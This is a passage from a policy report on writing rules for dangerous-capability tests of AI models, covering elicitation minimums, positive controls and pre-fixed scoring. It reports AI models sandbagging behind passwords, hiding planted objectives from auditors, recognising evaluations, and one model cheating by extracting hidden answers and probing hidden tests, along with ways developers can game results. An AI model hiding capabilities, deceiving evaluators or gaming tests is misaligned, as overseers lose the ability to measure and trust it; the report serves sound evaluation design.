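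Evaluators had to fix all spurious failures, even those that first appeared in the final test. They could repair the problem and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. They had to try seriously to reduce real failures on practice tasks, and any that remained in the final test counted against the model. They could stop improving the set-up once they had dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the top five if new ones kept appearing.

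That "top five" is one of the procedure's few numbers. Its recommendations were described as informed guesses and had not yet been used in a full evaluation. Its minimum scaffold also looks modest now, roughly like the basic agent in the example. But its treatment of spurious failures is still sound and would make a strong clause. Under it, a developer couldn't report 5% from a bare prompt without first reading the failed attempts and dealing with every refusal and crash.

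UK AISI has a checklist that it wrote to standardise practice among its own teams. Its summary names five kinds of technique:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to divide up the task
- tools such as a command line or the internet
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator picks the best
- an agent scaffold
- several copies of the model that criticise or debate each other

The list gives only examples and does not include fine-tuning, so a drafter who copied it into a mandatory clause would leave out the mechanism that matters most for downloadable models. The checklist also covers pilot studies, comparison against a suitable baseline and fixing egregious failures. The summary sets no minimum values and describes the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

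RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is closer to a legal text in its aims. It addresses providers covered by the EU's AI Act, and its suggestions are meant to promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all of which Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires. It covers both benchmarks and trials with human users, from design to documentation. The suggestions are preliminary, and no provider has to adopt them.

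The main US document is AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks that NIST released in January 2026. It is for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST says that such tests cannot meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, which a developer could quote to defend a cheap test.

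The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked the agency to address evaluations done for certification, since results are increasingly used in regulatory compliance and insurance. Addressing them would matter to anyone hoping to cite the document in a rule. AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft, and international guidance from July 2026 still linked to the initial version.

According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the NIST centre that wrote it had no permanent leader in early November and had stopped publishing its research. Its new name replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Later in November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft for comment until February 22. US guidance on uplift trials with human users is therefore still at an early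 stage.

The July guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document that Singapore AISI published. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the EU, wrote it for outside evaluators. The document lists many of the settings that change results, including reasoning effort, the company that serves the model, the number of trials, and whether safeguards are on.

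For most of these, the Network asks evaluators to document what they chose, and often to justify it. Its main numbers are percentages for dividing questions between tuning and final scoring, which it calls a rule of thumb. It sets no minimum for tokens or attempts. An evaluator could leave the safeguards on, run each question twice at low reasoning effort, and cite a small budget as the reason. The Network leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

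It also leaves out agents, adversarial testing of safeguards and trials with human users. It refers readers to other work on agents, including AI 800-2 and an example protocol by METR. These exclusions are reasonable in a guide for new evaluators, but they remove most of the mechanisms that the table of misusers requires.

The Network says that evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way, but that using identical prompts may be a mistake when the aim is to find out what a model can do. A requirement can therefore set the mechanism and the amount of effort for everyone, and leave the exact prompt to the evaluator.

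### One line in the rules for testing voting machines

Tests of US voting machines are the clearest example of the difference a single sentence can make. Before each election, officials feed a machine a *test deck*, a set of ballots with known votes, and compare the printed totals with the expected ones. *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (Walker, Bajaj and colleagues, 2022) compares the rules for these tests in all fifty states.

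A machine relies on a configuration file that records which position on the ballot belongs to which candidate. If somebody enters two candidates in the wrong order, each gets the other's votes. Whether the test reveals this depends on the deck, as in this contest with three candidates:

| Configuration | Totals from a deck with 5 votes each | Totals from a deck with 1, 2 and 3 votes |
|---|---|---|
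| Correct | Adams 5, Baker 5, Clark 5 | Adams 1, Baker 2, Clark 3 |
| Adams and Baker swapped | Adams 5, Baker 5, Clark 5 | Adams 2, Baker 1, Clark 3 |

When a test deck gives three candidates equal votes, the printout shows the same totals for all six ways of matching candidates to positions, so a wrong configuration goes unnoticed. Using more ballots doesn't help, since with 500 votes each the totals would still be the same after a swap. If every candidate has a different number of votes, each of the five wrong arrangements changes at least two totals.

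The rule that fixes this is that no two choices in a contest may receive the same number of votes. It costs little. If every one of k candidates must also receive at least one vote, the smallest deck that satisfies both conditions has

1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1) / 2 ballots

That makes 6 ballots for three candidates and 55 for ten, compared with 3 and 10 if each candidate gets a single vote.

All fifty states require some form of pre-election testing, and at least 40 require the test to include a vote for every choice. Walker and colleagues could confirm the rule against equal totals in only 17. The true number may be higher, because they counted a criterion as unmet if they found no evidence for it, and many states did not answer in detail. Errors in election configuration files contributed to wrong initial results in Pennsylvania in 2019, Michigan in 2020 and Georgia in 2022, and better testing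 would probably have prevented them.

Some states' rules for testing election equipment are similar to an outcome-only requirement. California, for example, tells local officials to follow the vendor's instructions, so the strength of the test depends on the vendor.

The sentence about unequal totals works because it requires a property that the test needs to reveal a particular error. Officials can still choose how many ballots to use and how to mark them, and anyone can check compliance by adding up the deck. "The test deck shall be adequate to detect configuration errors" would have the same aim, but an official whose deck had equal totals might sincerely believe it was adequate.

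One clerk told Walker and colleagues that she sometimes ignored the rule because real elections can end in ties, and she thought she should test for that too. This was sensible, but it meant the two tied candidates could have been swapped without anyone noticing. The researchers conclude that officials should be free to depart from the procedure only where this cannot weaken it, such as in extra rounds of testing. An AI requirement can apply the same principle by letting developers add mechanisms to the mandatory list but not replace them.

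The rule against equal totals catches only the error it was written for. It doesn't detect malicious software that works correctly during tests, or a machine with the wrong limit on how many candidates a voter may choose. Catching a wrong limit requires a separate rule. If voters may choose up to three candidates in a contest, the test deck should include one ballot with three choices and another with four. As few as eight states fully require this.

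States also seem to copy one another. Sixteen meet the same two basic criteria for a test's ability to detect errors and no others, and many of these have similarly worded laws. Walker and colleagues could not find the common source, but they think the pattern suggests that better model legislation could spread. The EU Code is an obvious text for other drafters of AI rules to copy, so its "such as" matters more.

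### Minimums relative to a reference

The voting rule contains no number that can go out of date. Minimums for AI tests often become outdated, as AISI's 2.5-million-token budget for hacking tasks did. A drafter can partly avoid this by tying the minimum to something that changes with the technology.

A published baseline scaffold is one such reference. The clause could work like this:

1. The regulator names a scaffold that anyone can download, or a rule for choosing one, such as the best performer on a stated public benchmark six months before the test.
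2. The developer runs its model in that scaffold and in its own, on the same harmless practice tasks, with the same token budget.
3. It uses whichever scaffold scored higher for the dangerous-capability test.
4. It reports both scores.

Requiring the developer to use the better of its own scaffold and the baseline avoids arguments over whether the two are close enough when chance alone can move a score by several points. It also lets the developer keep its own scaffold secret, because outsiders can rerun the baseline and see what the developer had to beat. Developers already know how to run a public scaffold. OpenAI used one called Agentless when it reported o1's results on SWE-bench Verified. The clause would mainly exclude bare and broken scaffolds.

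Evaluators can also use older models as a reference. Under the 2024 procedure for agents, they expected a new model to be no worse than the previous generation at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. If it is noticeably worse, the likely cause is the set-up, which evaluators should fix before they count the results. The Network also recommends comparing early results with published scores and looking into large discrepancies, in case the provider is serving a degraded version of the model.

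A minimum based on a developer's own marketing may be the hardest to game. The rule could require a dangerous-capability test to use at least the reasoning effort, memory, token budget and number of attempts behind the developer's highest advertised score for the same model. This resembles the comparison that the EU's drafters removed from the Code, but it relies on published results instead of the company's internal techniques. A developer could lower the minimum only by advertising weaker results, which would reduce its sales. The rule doesn't help with a developer that advertises no scores, and settings that suit a mathematics benchmark may be wrong for a hacking test.

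Relative minimums have a weakness that fixed numbers don't, because the reference can be poor. A public scaffold may go without maintenance for a year, and if companies help to choose the baseline, they have an interest in choosing a weak one. A safer clause combines both kinds:

required budget = the larger of a fixed floor and the reference value

Suppose the floor is 10 million tokens per attempt and the reference is the longest run that the developer sells to customers. A company whose product allows 40 million tokens has to test with at least 40 million, and if it raises the limit to 200 million next year, it has to test with at least 200 million. A company whose product stops at 2 million still has to use 10 million. The regulator needs to revise the floor occasionally, but a late revision does less damage because the most capable products usually allow more tokens than the floor requires.

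Some settings don't need a reference because they are yes-or-no choices. A requirement can simply mandate that evaluators preserve the model's reasoning between steps, test the version that the company will release, or use a version that rarely refuses. Fine-tuning is harder to specify because no widely accepted public baseline establishes how much is enough. Until one exists, a drafter could require the developer to show that training improved the model's score on practice tasks, and to continue training until another round of the same size adds less than a stated number of points. This doesn't guarantee that the training was good, but it rules out minimal efforts such as an hour of training on a dozen examples.

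## Requiring proof that the test could have found the capability

A drafter who names mechanisms and sets minimums has to guess which settings will matter for future models. A rule can instead let the developer choose the settings and require proof that they work. Under such a rule, a negative result counts only if the same protocol also finds the capability in a positive control, a case where it is known to exist. If a bare prompt misses the capability in the control, the developer can't use that prompt to show that another model lacks it.

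### What drug regulators ask for

Drug companies often run trials to show that a new drug works better than a placebo. Carelessness in these trials hurts the company, because the drug looks weaker when patients forget their pills. In a *non-inferiority* trial, the company tries to show that its drug is not much worse than an established one. Forgotten pills help the company in this kind of trial, because two drugs that nobody takes will perform equally well.

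The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on choosing control groups, an international text known as ICH E10, warns that companies may have a "much weaker stimulus" to run a good trial when they hope to find no difference. Such a trial needs *assay sensitivity*, the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or useless one. For example, antidepressants that work often fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials. If a new antidepressant matches an old one, neither may have had any effect in that trial.

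A company can check whether its trial was able to detect an effect by giving one group of patients the new drug, another the established drug and a third a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect. Without a placebo group, the company has to show that earlier trials of similar design regularly detected such effects, and that it ran the new one the same way. The same text applies to European companies, because EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, tells them to read its draft guideline on non-inferiority trials together with E10.

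FDA's advice on testing for side effects is the closest parallel to an AI evaluation. Suppose a company wants to show that its drug doesn't damage the liver, and finds equally little damage in the drug and placebo groups. That result is reassuring only if the trial would have detected damage had the drug caused it. FDA advises that such a study should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect.

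A claim that an AI system lacks a capability has the same structure, and many mistakes in testing it also help the party making the claim. The comparison with drug trials is this report's own. None of the AI studies discussed below makes it, although other authors may have.

Controls are easier to add in AI testing than in drug trials, because no patient has to go without treatment. But a model, unlike a drug, can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 by the evaluation organisation Apollo. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an evaluation.

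### What a negative result is worth

The value of a negative result depends on the test's *detection rate*, the share of capable models that it catches. Suppose 100 of 200 models have a dangerous capability and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 30% of the capable models, it misses 70, so 170 models get a negative result and 70 of those (41%) have the capability. If it catches 95%, it misses only five, and about 5% of the 105 models with a negative result have the capability.

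In general, if p is the probability before the test that a model has the capability, and d is the detection rate, then

probability after a negative result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Detection rate | Starting probability 20% | Starting probability 50% | Starting probability 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

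The right-hand column applies to a new model whose predecessor came close to the threshold. Even when a very good test finds nothing, there is a 17% chance that such a model is dangerous, and a poor test barely changes the starting estimate.

Repeating a weak test helps little if every repetition has the same flaw. If nine tests all lack a tool that the task requires, they fail for the same reason, and together they detect no more than one would. Nine tests that each catch 30% of capable models will together miss only about 4% if their failures are independent.

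Tests do produce false alarms. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that exploited flaws in the tasks or scoring. Such errors matter a great deal when interpreting a positive result but little when interpreting a negative one. With a 50% starting probability and 95% detection, raising the false-alarm rate from zero to 10% increases the probability that the model has the capability despite a negative result only from 4.8% to 5.3%.

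This arithmetic is useless without a value for d. A developer can't get that value by testing only the new model, so it must also run the protocol on models known to have the capability.

### Models trained to hide what they can do

One way to get such a model is to train a capable one to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the skill is still there, while the testers have to find the skill without it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using fairly small models on coding, mathematics, code criticism and multiple-choice questions.

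On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the recovered performance often stayed far below the true level, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude.

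They also tried rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it good examples. That often worked too, but less reliably, particularly in mathematics, where the locked model got few answers right and so received few rewards.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used models that were locked more robustly. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), it found that fine-tuning could still bring out the hidden skills. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the most robust models.

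Taylor and colleagues' own experiment, which UK AISI led, was closer to a real evaluation because the testers didn't know which models had hidden capabilities. One team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless given a password. The other three were benign, though two had odd behaviors meant to confuse the testers. A second team then had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, followed by 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune them.

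In the first phase, the testers classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three benign models and were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Fine-tuning later exposed Cedar and cleared one of the benign models. The testers ran out of time to train Oak on hacking tasks, the only ones where it underperformed, and became less suspicious of it. They finished with two correct out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

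The researchers completed the missing tests after the game, when they knew the answers:

| Method | Cedar (underperformed on most tasks) | Oak (underperformed only on hacking) | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Little gain | 8-point gain on hacking | Often gained as much or more |
| Fine-tuning on one correct solution to the same kind of task | Full recovery | About 35-point gain on hacking | Sometimes gained about 10 points, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
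| Fine-tuning on a different task | Large gains | Almost no gain on hacking | Sometimes gained |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. This helps a drafter, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whether or not an earlier failure was deliberate. If fine-tuning brings out a skill, the developer has to deal with it. The games also support specifying fine-tuning on the same kind of task, since training on other tasks failed completely with Oak.

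But fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching the model something new. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by about 35 points, whereas its password unlocked only 13. The tic-tac-toe gains are even weaker evidence that a model already had the capability, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. A good set of controls therefore includes a model known to lack the capability, whose gain shows how much the protocol itself teaches.

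The games don't provide a value for d. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates because the games involved ten models, including those in an easier practice game, and only one group of testers.

### Blind audits of planted objectives

Similar experiments have planted a hidden aim or habit instead of a hidden skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and not to admit it. Four teams then audited the model without knowing this, and three identified the objective. Those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the fourth team, which had no access to them, failed. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model is in a position more like the fourth team's.

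Four teams and one model are too few to give a useful rate, either. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran many more audits by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, across 56 models, varying how the models learned each behaviour and how thoroughly they were trained not to confess it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

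The last column below shows the earlier formula applied to some of their results, with a starting probability of 50% and a failed audit counted as a negative result.

| Result | Success rate | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool on the easiest group of models | 86.6% | 12% |
| Best tool on all models | 58.0% | 30% |
| Ordinary chat on all models | 35.5% | 39% |
| Average of all tools on the hardest group | 22.2% | 44% |

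That column is only illustrative, because the benchmark tests for behaviours instead of capabilities and has no benign models, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. The success rates are still a useful warning. The best tool looks reliable on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer that could choose its own controls could report a detection rate near 90% with a method that adds almost nothing to ordinary chat in harder cases.

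More tools didn't always help. One meant to make the models more honest cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because it elicited false confessions of faults and the agent followed these false leads. A rule that only named this tool would have made the audit worse, but requiring a positive control would have exposed the problem.

Anthropic has applied the idea to the audit it uses before releasing its own models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person working with an automated agent found all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. This is close to what a regulator might ask for, since the company tested a method it uses in practice. However, the three models had no training in concealment, so the result shows only that the audit can catch an overt saboteur.

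### Are planted capabilities a fair substitute?

The main objection to these experiments is that a planted capability may be easier or harder to recover than a natural one. If so, the detection rate measured on the controls does not apply to the model being evaluated.

There is some evidence that planted capabilities are easier to elicit than ones a model hides without being trained to. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, and researchers have recently strengthened the skill it hides. In a small experiment with toy models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues add that a model sandbagging for its own reasons might resist elicitation in ways that theirs did not.

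Other differences could make underperformance easier to catch. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about it. A current model that decided to sandbag might well leave signs of this in its written reasoning. Models that underperform by accident may also be easier to catch than ones an expert team trained specifically to fool the testers.

A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a broader version of the objection about *alignment* tests, which check whether a model has harmful aims. A developer can try to show that such a test is reliable by using capability evaluations to check whether the actual model can fool it, or auditing games to check whether it catches behaviours planted in similar models. The post argues that neither current capability evaluations nor auditing games strongly support that claim.

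This objection is a good reason not to read a 95% success rate on planted models as a 95% detection rate for natural capabilities. It is a much weaker reason to do without controls, because if planted capabilities are easier to find, a protocol that misses them has little chance of finding natural ones, and its negative results should be thrown out.

Sheshadri and colleagues use many types of planted model, since nobody knows which type most resembles future systems. A regulator can go further and judge the protocol by its worst result across the types, because strong results on easy models could hide a complete failure on hard ones in an average.

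A more basic limitation is that password-locked models test for only one kind of failure. Greenblatt and colleagues designed them to represent skills that the right prompt would reveal, and warn that evaluators may learn little from them about what tools or further training could add. In the running example, the developer's bare prompt scored 5% mostly because the model had no tools, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. Ordinary models with known abilities would expose the lack of tools, but a password-locked model that answers written questions would not.

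### Cheaper controls

The simplest control, which the International Network recommends, is to compare results with published scores. This can reveal broken tools, lost memory and low token budgets at little cost.

This approach works only if the published result includes enough detail to reproduce it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined roughly 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. A regulator could avoid much of this trouble by publishing a few reference results itself, with every setting included.

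The published score may also come from a weak test, and matching it would then show only that the new test is equally weak. A stronger control is a *reference model* that another team has already elicited thoroughly on the dangerous task, or on a harmless task that needs the same skills.

Suppose a full effort gets a score of 40% from a reference model, and the three protocols from the running example do about as well on it as on the new model. The rule requires a protocol to recover at least 90% of the known score, which is 36%. The bare prompt gets 5% and the basic agent 18%, so their negative results on the new model don't count. The developer must find a protocol that reaches 36%, but can choose how. If the threshold were only 40% of the known score, or 16%, the basic agent would pass.

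Reference models have two drawbacks. A developer can tune its protocol to a familiar reference model and then get much less out of the new one, since the best scaffold and prompt vary by model. And the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to serve as its reference. A password-locked copy of the new model helps with both problems. The developer locks a harmless skill that the model is known to have, such as solving practice hacking challenges, and asks a separate team to recover it:

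share recovered = (score found − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If the copy scores 10% when locked and 50% with the password, a team that raises its score to 42% without the password has recovered 80% of the hidden skill. A share well above 100%, as with Oak, suggests that the protocol also taught the model something.

The third low-effort control is to check that the tasks can be completed. A model can't pass a task with a missing file or a wrong answer key, and a developer that wants a low score has no reason to repair one. OpenAI's playbook treats broken problems as a standard risk to validity. Evaluators can check for them by having a person, or a script with the correct solution, complete each task in the environment the model will use, then confirming that the scoring software accepts the result. Without this check, impossible tasks can pull a capable model's score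 below a threshold, just as refusals can.

OpenAI's playbook comes close to requiring a positive control. It calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and advises evaluators to look for refusals, sandbagging and broken tasks. It also says that OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in its Codex harness. But evaluators could do all of this without learning whether their protocol can find a capability the model has.

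### What the clause should contain

A sentence such as "The developer shall validate its protocol with a positive control" would have a very cheap reading. The developer could pick an old model with an obvious skill, tell its staff which model it was, and keep trying until they found the skill. The clause has to settle these points:

1. *The controls.* A regulator or outside evaluator should choose them, or at least draw them from a pool that the developer doesn't control. They should include an ordinary reference model, more than one type of planted model if the developer needs to rule out sandbagging, and a model known to lack the capability.
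2. *Evidence that the capability is there.* This has to come from something other than the protocol under test, such as a password or an earlier full-effort result. Harmless tasks are usually the right choice, because teaching a model a dangerous skill to create a control would itself be risky.
3. *The same protocol.* The controls get the same tools, budgets, attempts, staff time and scoring as the new model. If the developer changes any of these later, it runs the controls again. Prompts can differ between models, as long as the team spends equal effort on each.
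4. *Blinding.* The people doing the elicitation shouldn't know which models are controls, since they could otherwise work harder on those. Where the models are too easy to recognise, separate teams with equal time are the next best option.
5. *A pass mark.* The clause states what share of the known capability the protocol must recover on each type of control. The capability threshold should fall by the same proportion. If a protocol recovers 90% of what a model can do, a model that could really reach 20% may score only 18%.
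6. *Working tasks.* Someone has to have solved every scored task in the test environment. Tasks that fail this check don't count towards the total.
7. *A record of every control run.* A developer that fails four times and passes on the fifth has a less reliable protocol than its final report suggests.
8. *The consequence of failure.* A negative result from a protocol that fails its controls is no result. Until the developer has a valid one, it has to apply the safeguards that a positive result would trigger.

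The last point changes the developer's incentives most, because a weak test no longer avoids the loss (L) from an unwelcome result.

The number of controls is harder to set. A protocol that finds only 75% of planted capabilities has about a 6% chance of finding ten out of ten, so a handful of controls can expose a bad test but cannot prove a 95% detection rate. The AISI testers spent 240 person-hours on five models, or six working weeks for one person, and did not finish. Demanding that much work for every interim version of a model would be unreasonable. Solvability checks and a reference model take little enough effort that a regulator could require them for any evaluation that supports an inability claim, and it could reserve blind tests with planted models for the most severe risks.

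Requirements that include positive controls still need to name mechanisms, because a protocol can pass every control and miss a skill that appears only with a tool or a type of training that none of the controls needed. Naming a mechanism covers weaknesses that drafters already know about, and controls can reveal ones they did not foresee, such as a tool that crashes only during long runs. Controls also provide a concrete way to apply an equivalence clause, because a developer that wants to replace fine-tuning with a newer method can show that the new method recovers at least as much from the same controls.

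## Fixing the scoring and the stopping rules in advance

A developer that names strong mechanisms, meets every minimum and passes its positive controls can still get the verdict it wants by deciding after the test how to count the results. It can choose what counts as a success, how to combine repeated attempts, which runs to throw out, who grades them, when to stop, and which number to compare with the threshold. Changing any of these takes almost no effort, so a requirement should fix them before the test.

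### Three results from one set of runs

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses a 50% success rate for its horizon, while UK AISI used 80% for hacking tasks.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

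| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

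If a developer had to show that its model's horizon was below 48 hours, Sol would pass under METR's standard rule and fail under the other two.

The standard rule is cautious when someone wants to show what a model can do, because it gives no credit for successes that might not carry over to real work. For an inability claim, it is the most lenient of the three. When a model steals the answer, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task. A developer claiming inability would therefore benefit from a model that cheats a lot. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect the cheating rate, so the developer would also have some control over it.

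Counting every cheating run as a success is also a problem, because a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, in reply to the objection that "a win is a win", since finding a shortcut takes ability too. The argument is right for most software tasks but less convincing for hacking, where breaking into the scoring system may be exactly the skill the evaluators are looking for.

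Under a better rule for inability claims, evaluators would treat a cheating run as a missing result, close the loophole and run the task again. If they couldn't, they would calculate the score both ways and accept the claim only if both scores supported it. With a 48-hour threshold, Sol's developer would have no valid result and would have to repair the test.

### Combining repeated attempts

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

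1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

A developer could truthfully report either number. Other common ways of combining attempts give other results, as the table shows for two imaginary models that have the same chance of success on every task.

| A task counts as solved if... | Model with a 10% chance per attempt | Model with an 80% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt succeeds | 10% | 80% |
| At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 65% | Over 99.9% |
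| Most of five attempts succeed | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five attempts succeed | 0.001% | 33% |

The last rule suits a customer-service agent, which has to be right every time. If it were applied to a dangerous capability, it would make a model that usually succeeds look fairly harmless. The requirement should count attempts the way an attacker would. An attacker who can retry a hacking tool many times needs only one success, so "at least one of ten" reflects the danger better than the average does. If a failed attempt would alert the victim, the single-attempt rate is more relevant.

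The developer should also report results for each task, since an average doesn't show whether a model succeeds occasionally on every task or always on the same few. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who ran every task five times, recommends reporting how much each task's result varies between runs, which helps to tell these cases apart.

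### What zero successes can show

A model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a fair chance of success. If its true chance is p, the probability of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10. The *95% upper bound* is the value of p at which a run of failures this long would happen only 5% of the time. For n attempts without a success,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
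|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%, so the result can't support a claim that the rate is below 20%, even though the reported score is zero. A model with a 26% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if an attacker made ten more attempts.

A developer claiming inability should compare the upper bound with the threshold. Suppose the basic agent in the running example solves 18 of 100 tasks. Its score of 18% is below the 20% threshold, but its upper bound is about 25%, so the result doesn't establish that the model is below the threshold. To support the claim, the agent could solve at most 13 of 100 tasks, or about 178 of 1,000. The wide margin of error on a small test counts against the developer, so a developer with a safe model has a reason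 to run a larger test.

Time horizons need the same treatment. Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule would fall below a 24-hour threshold, but the upper end of the interval, 40 hours, would exceed it. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours.

The rule also has to specify whether the bound applies only to the tasks in the test or to similar tasks in general. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider confidence interval because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. Threshold claims are nearly always about the wider population, since no attacker is limited to the tasks in the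 test. A developer therefore can't treat ten attempts at each of ten tasks as 100 independent results, because more attempts improve the estimate for those ten tasks but provide little information about other tasks.

The upper bound accounts only for chance variation. If a model solves 5 of 100 tasks with the bare prompt, the upper bound is about 10%, well below the threshold, even if the model would solve 40% with full elicitation effort. Statistics can't correct for weak elicitation or for a protocol that couldn't have found the capability.

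### Discarded runs and early stopping

Suppose 20 of the basic agent's 100 runs crashed, and it solved 18 of the other 80 tasks. Its score is 18% if the crashes count as failures, but 22.5%, above the threshold, if the evaluators leave them out.

METR's (2024) guidelines for testing agents classify failures as spurious or real, and include a check for abuse of this distinction. Evaluators may exclude or repeat runs because of spurious failures, but this should not lower the total score, and a significant drop is evidence of gaming. Evaluators who want to exclude a high-scoring task because the model has memorised the solution need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known answer.

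Sometimes the task is broken. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found errors in 25. In some, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent was told to follow. Others had ambiguous instructions, or faults in the database or grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the share of tasks that models solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

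Part of such a rise may come from how the researchers searched for faulty tasks. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing those raises the average score whether or not they are faulty. The researchers checked each task by hand, which makes this less of a worry. Faulty tasks can also inflate scores. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. A requirement should therefore have evaluators identify faulty tasks without knowing how the model under test performed on them.

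Stopping rules matter for a similar reason. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. If the developer can run five batches of ten and choose which one to report, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one batch with no successes. It can then report that batch without fabricating any data, by describing the other four as debugging.

The requirement should fix the number of tasks and attempts in advance and count every run after the official test begins. It can let the developer stop early once the model has clearly crossed the threshold, because more runs wouldn't change the outcome. It should never let the developer stop early on the grounds that the model has failed so far.

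### Separate tasks for tuning and for the result

Evaluators who improve their prompts on the same tasks that they report can end up with a score that is too high, because the prompts may contain hints that help only with those tasks. They can avoid this by keeping some tasks aside. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document suggests three sets with no overlap:

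- two to five tasks for exploring by hand how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the reported result, which evaluators don't look at while tuning

A developer that wants a low score may instead be tempted to tune on too few tasks. A scaffold that suits five tasks perfectly may do worse on the rest than a more general one. METR advises evaluators to check whether the agent scores much higher on the tuning tasks than on the final ones, and whether a less specialised agent would do better on the final set.

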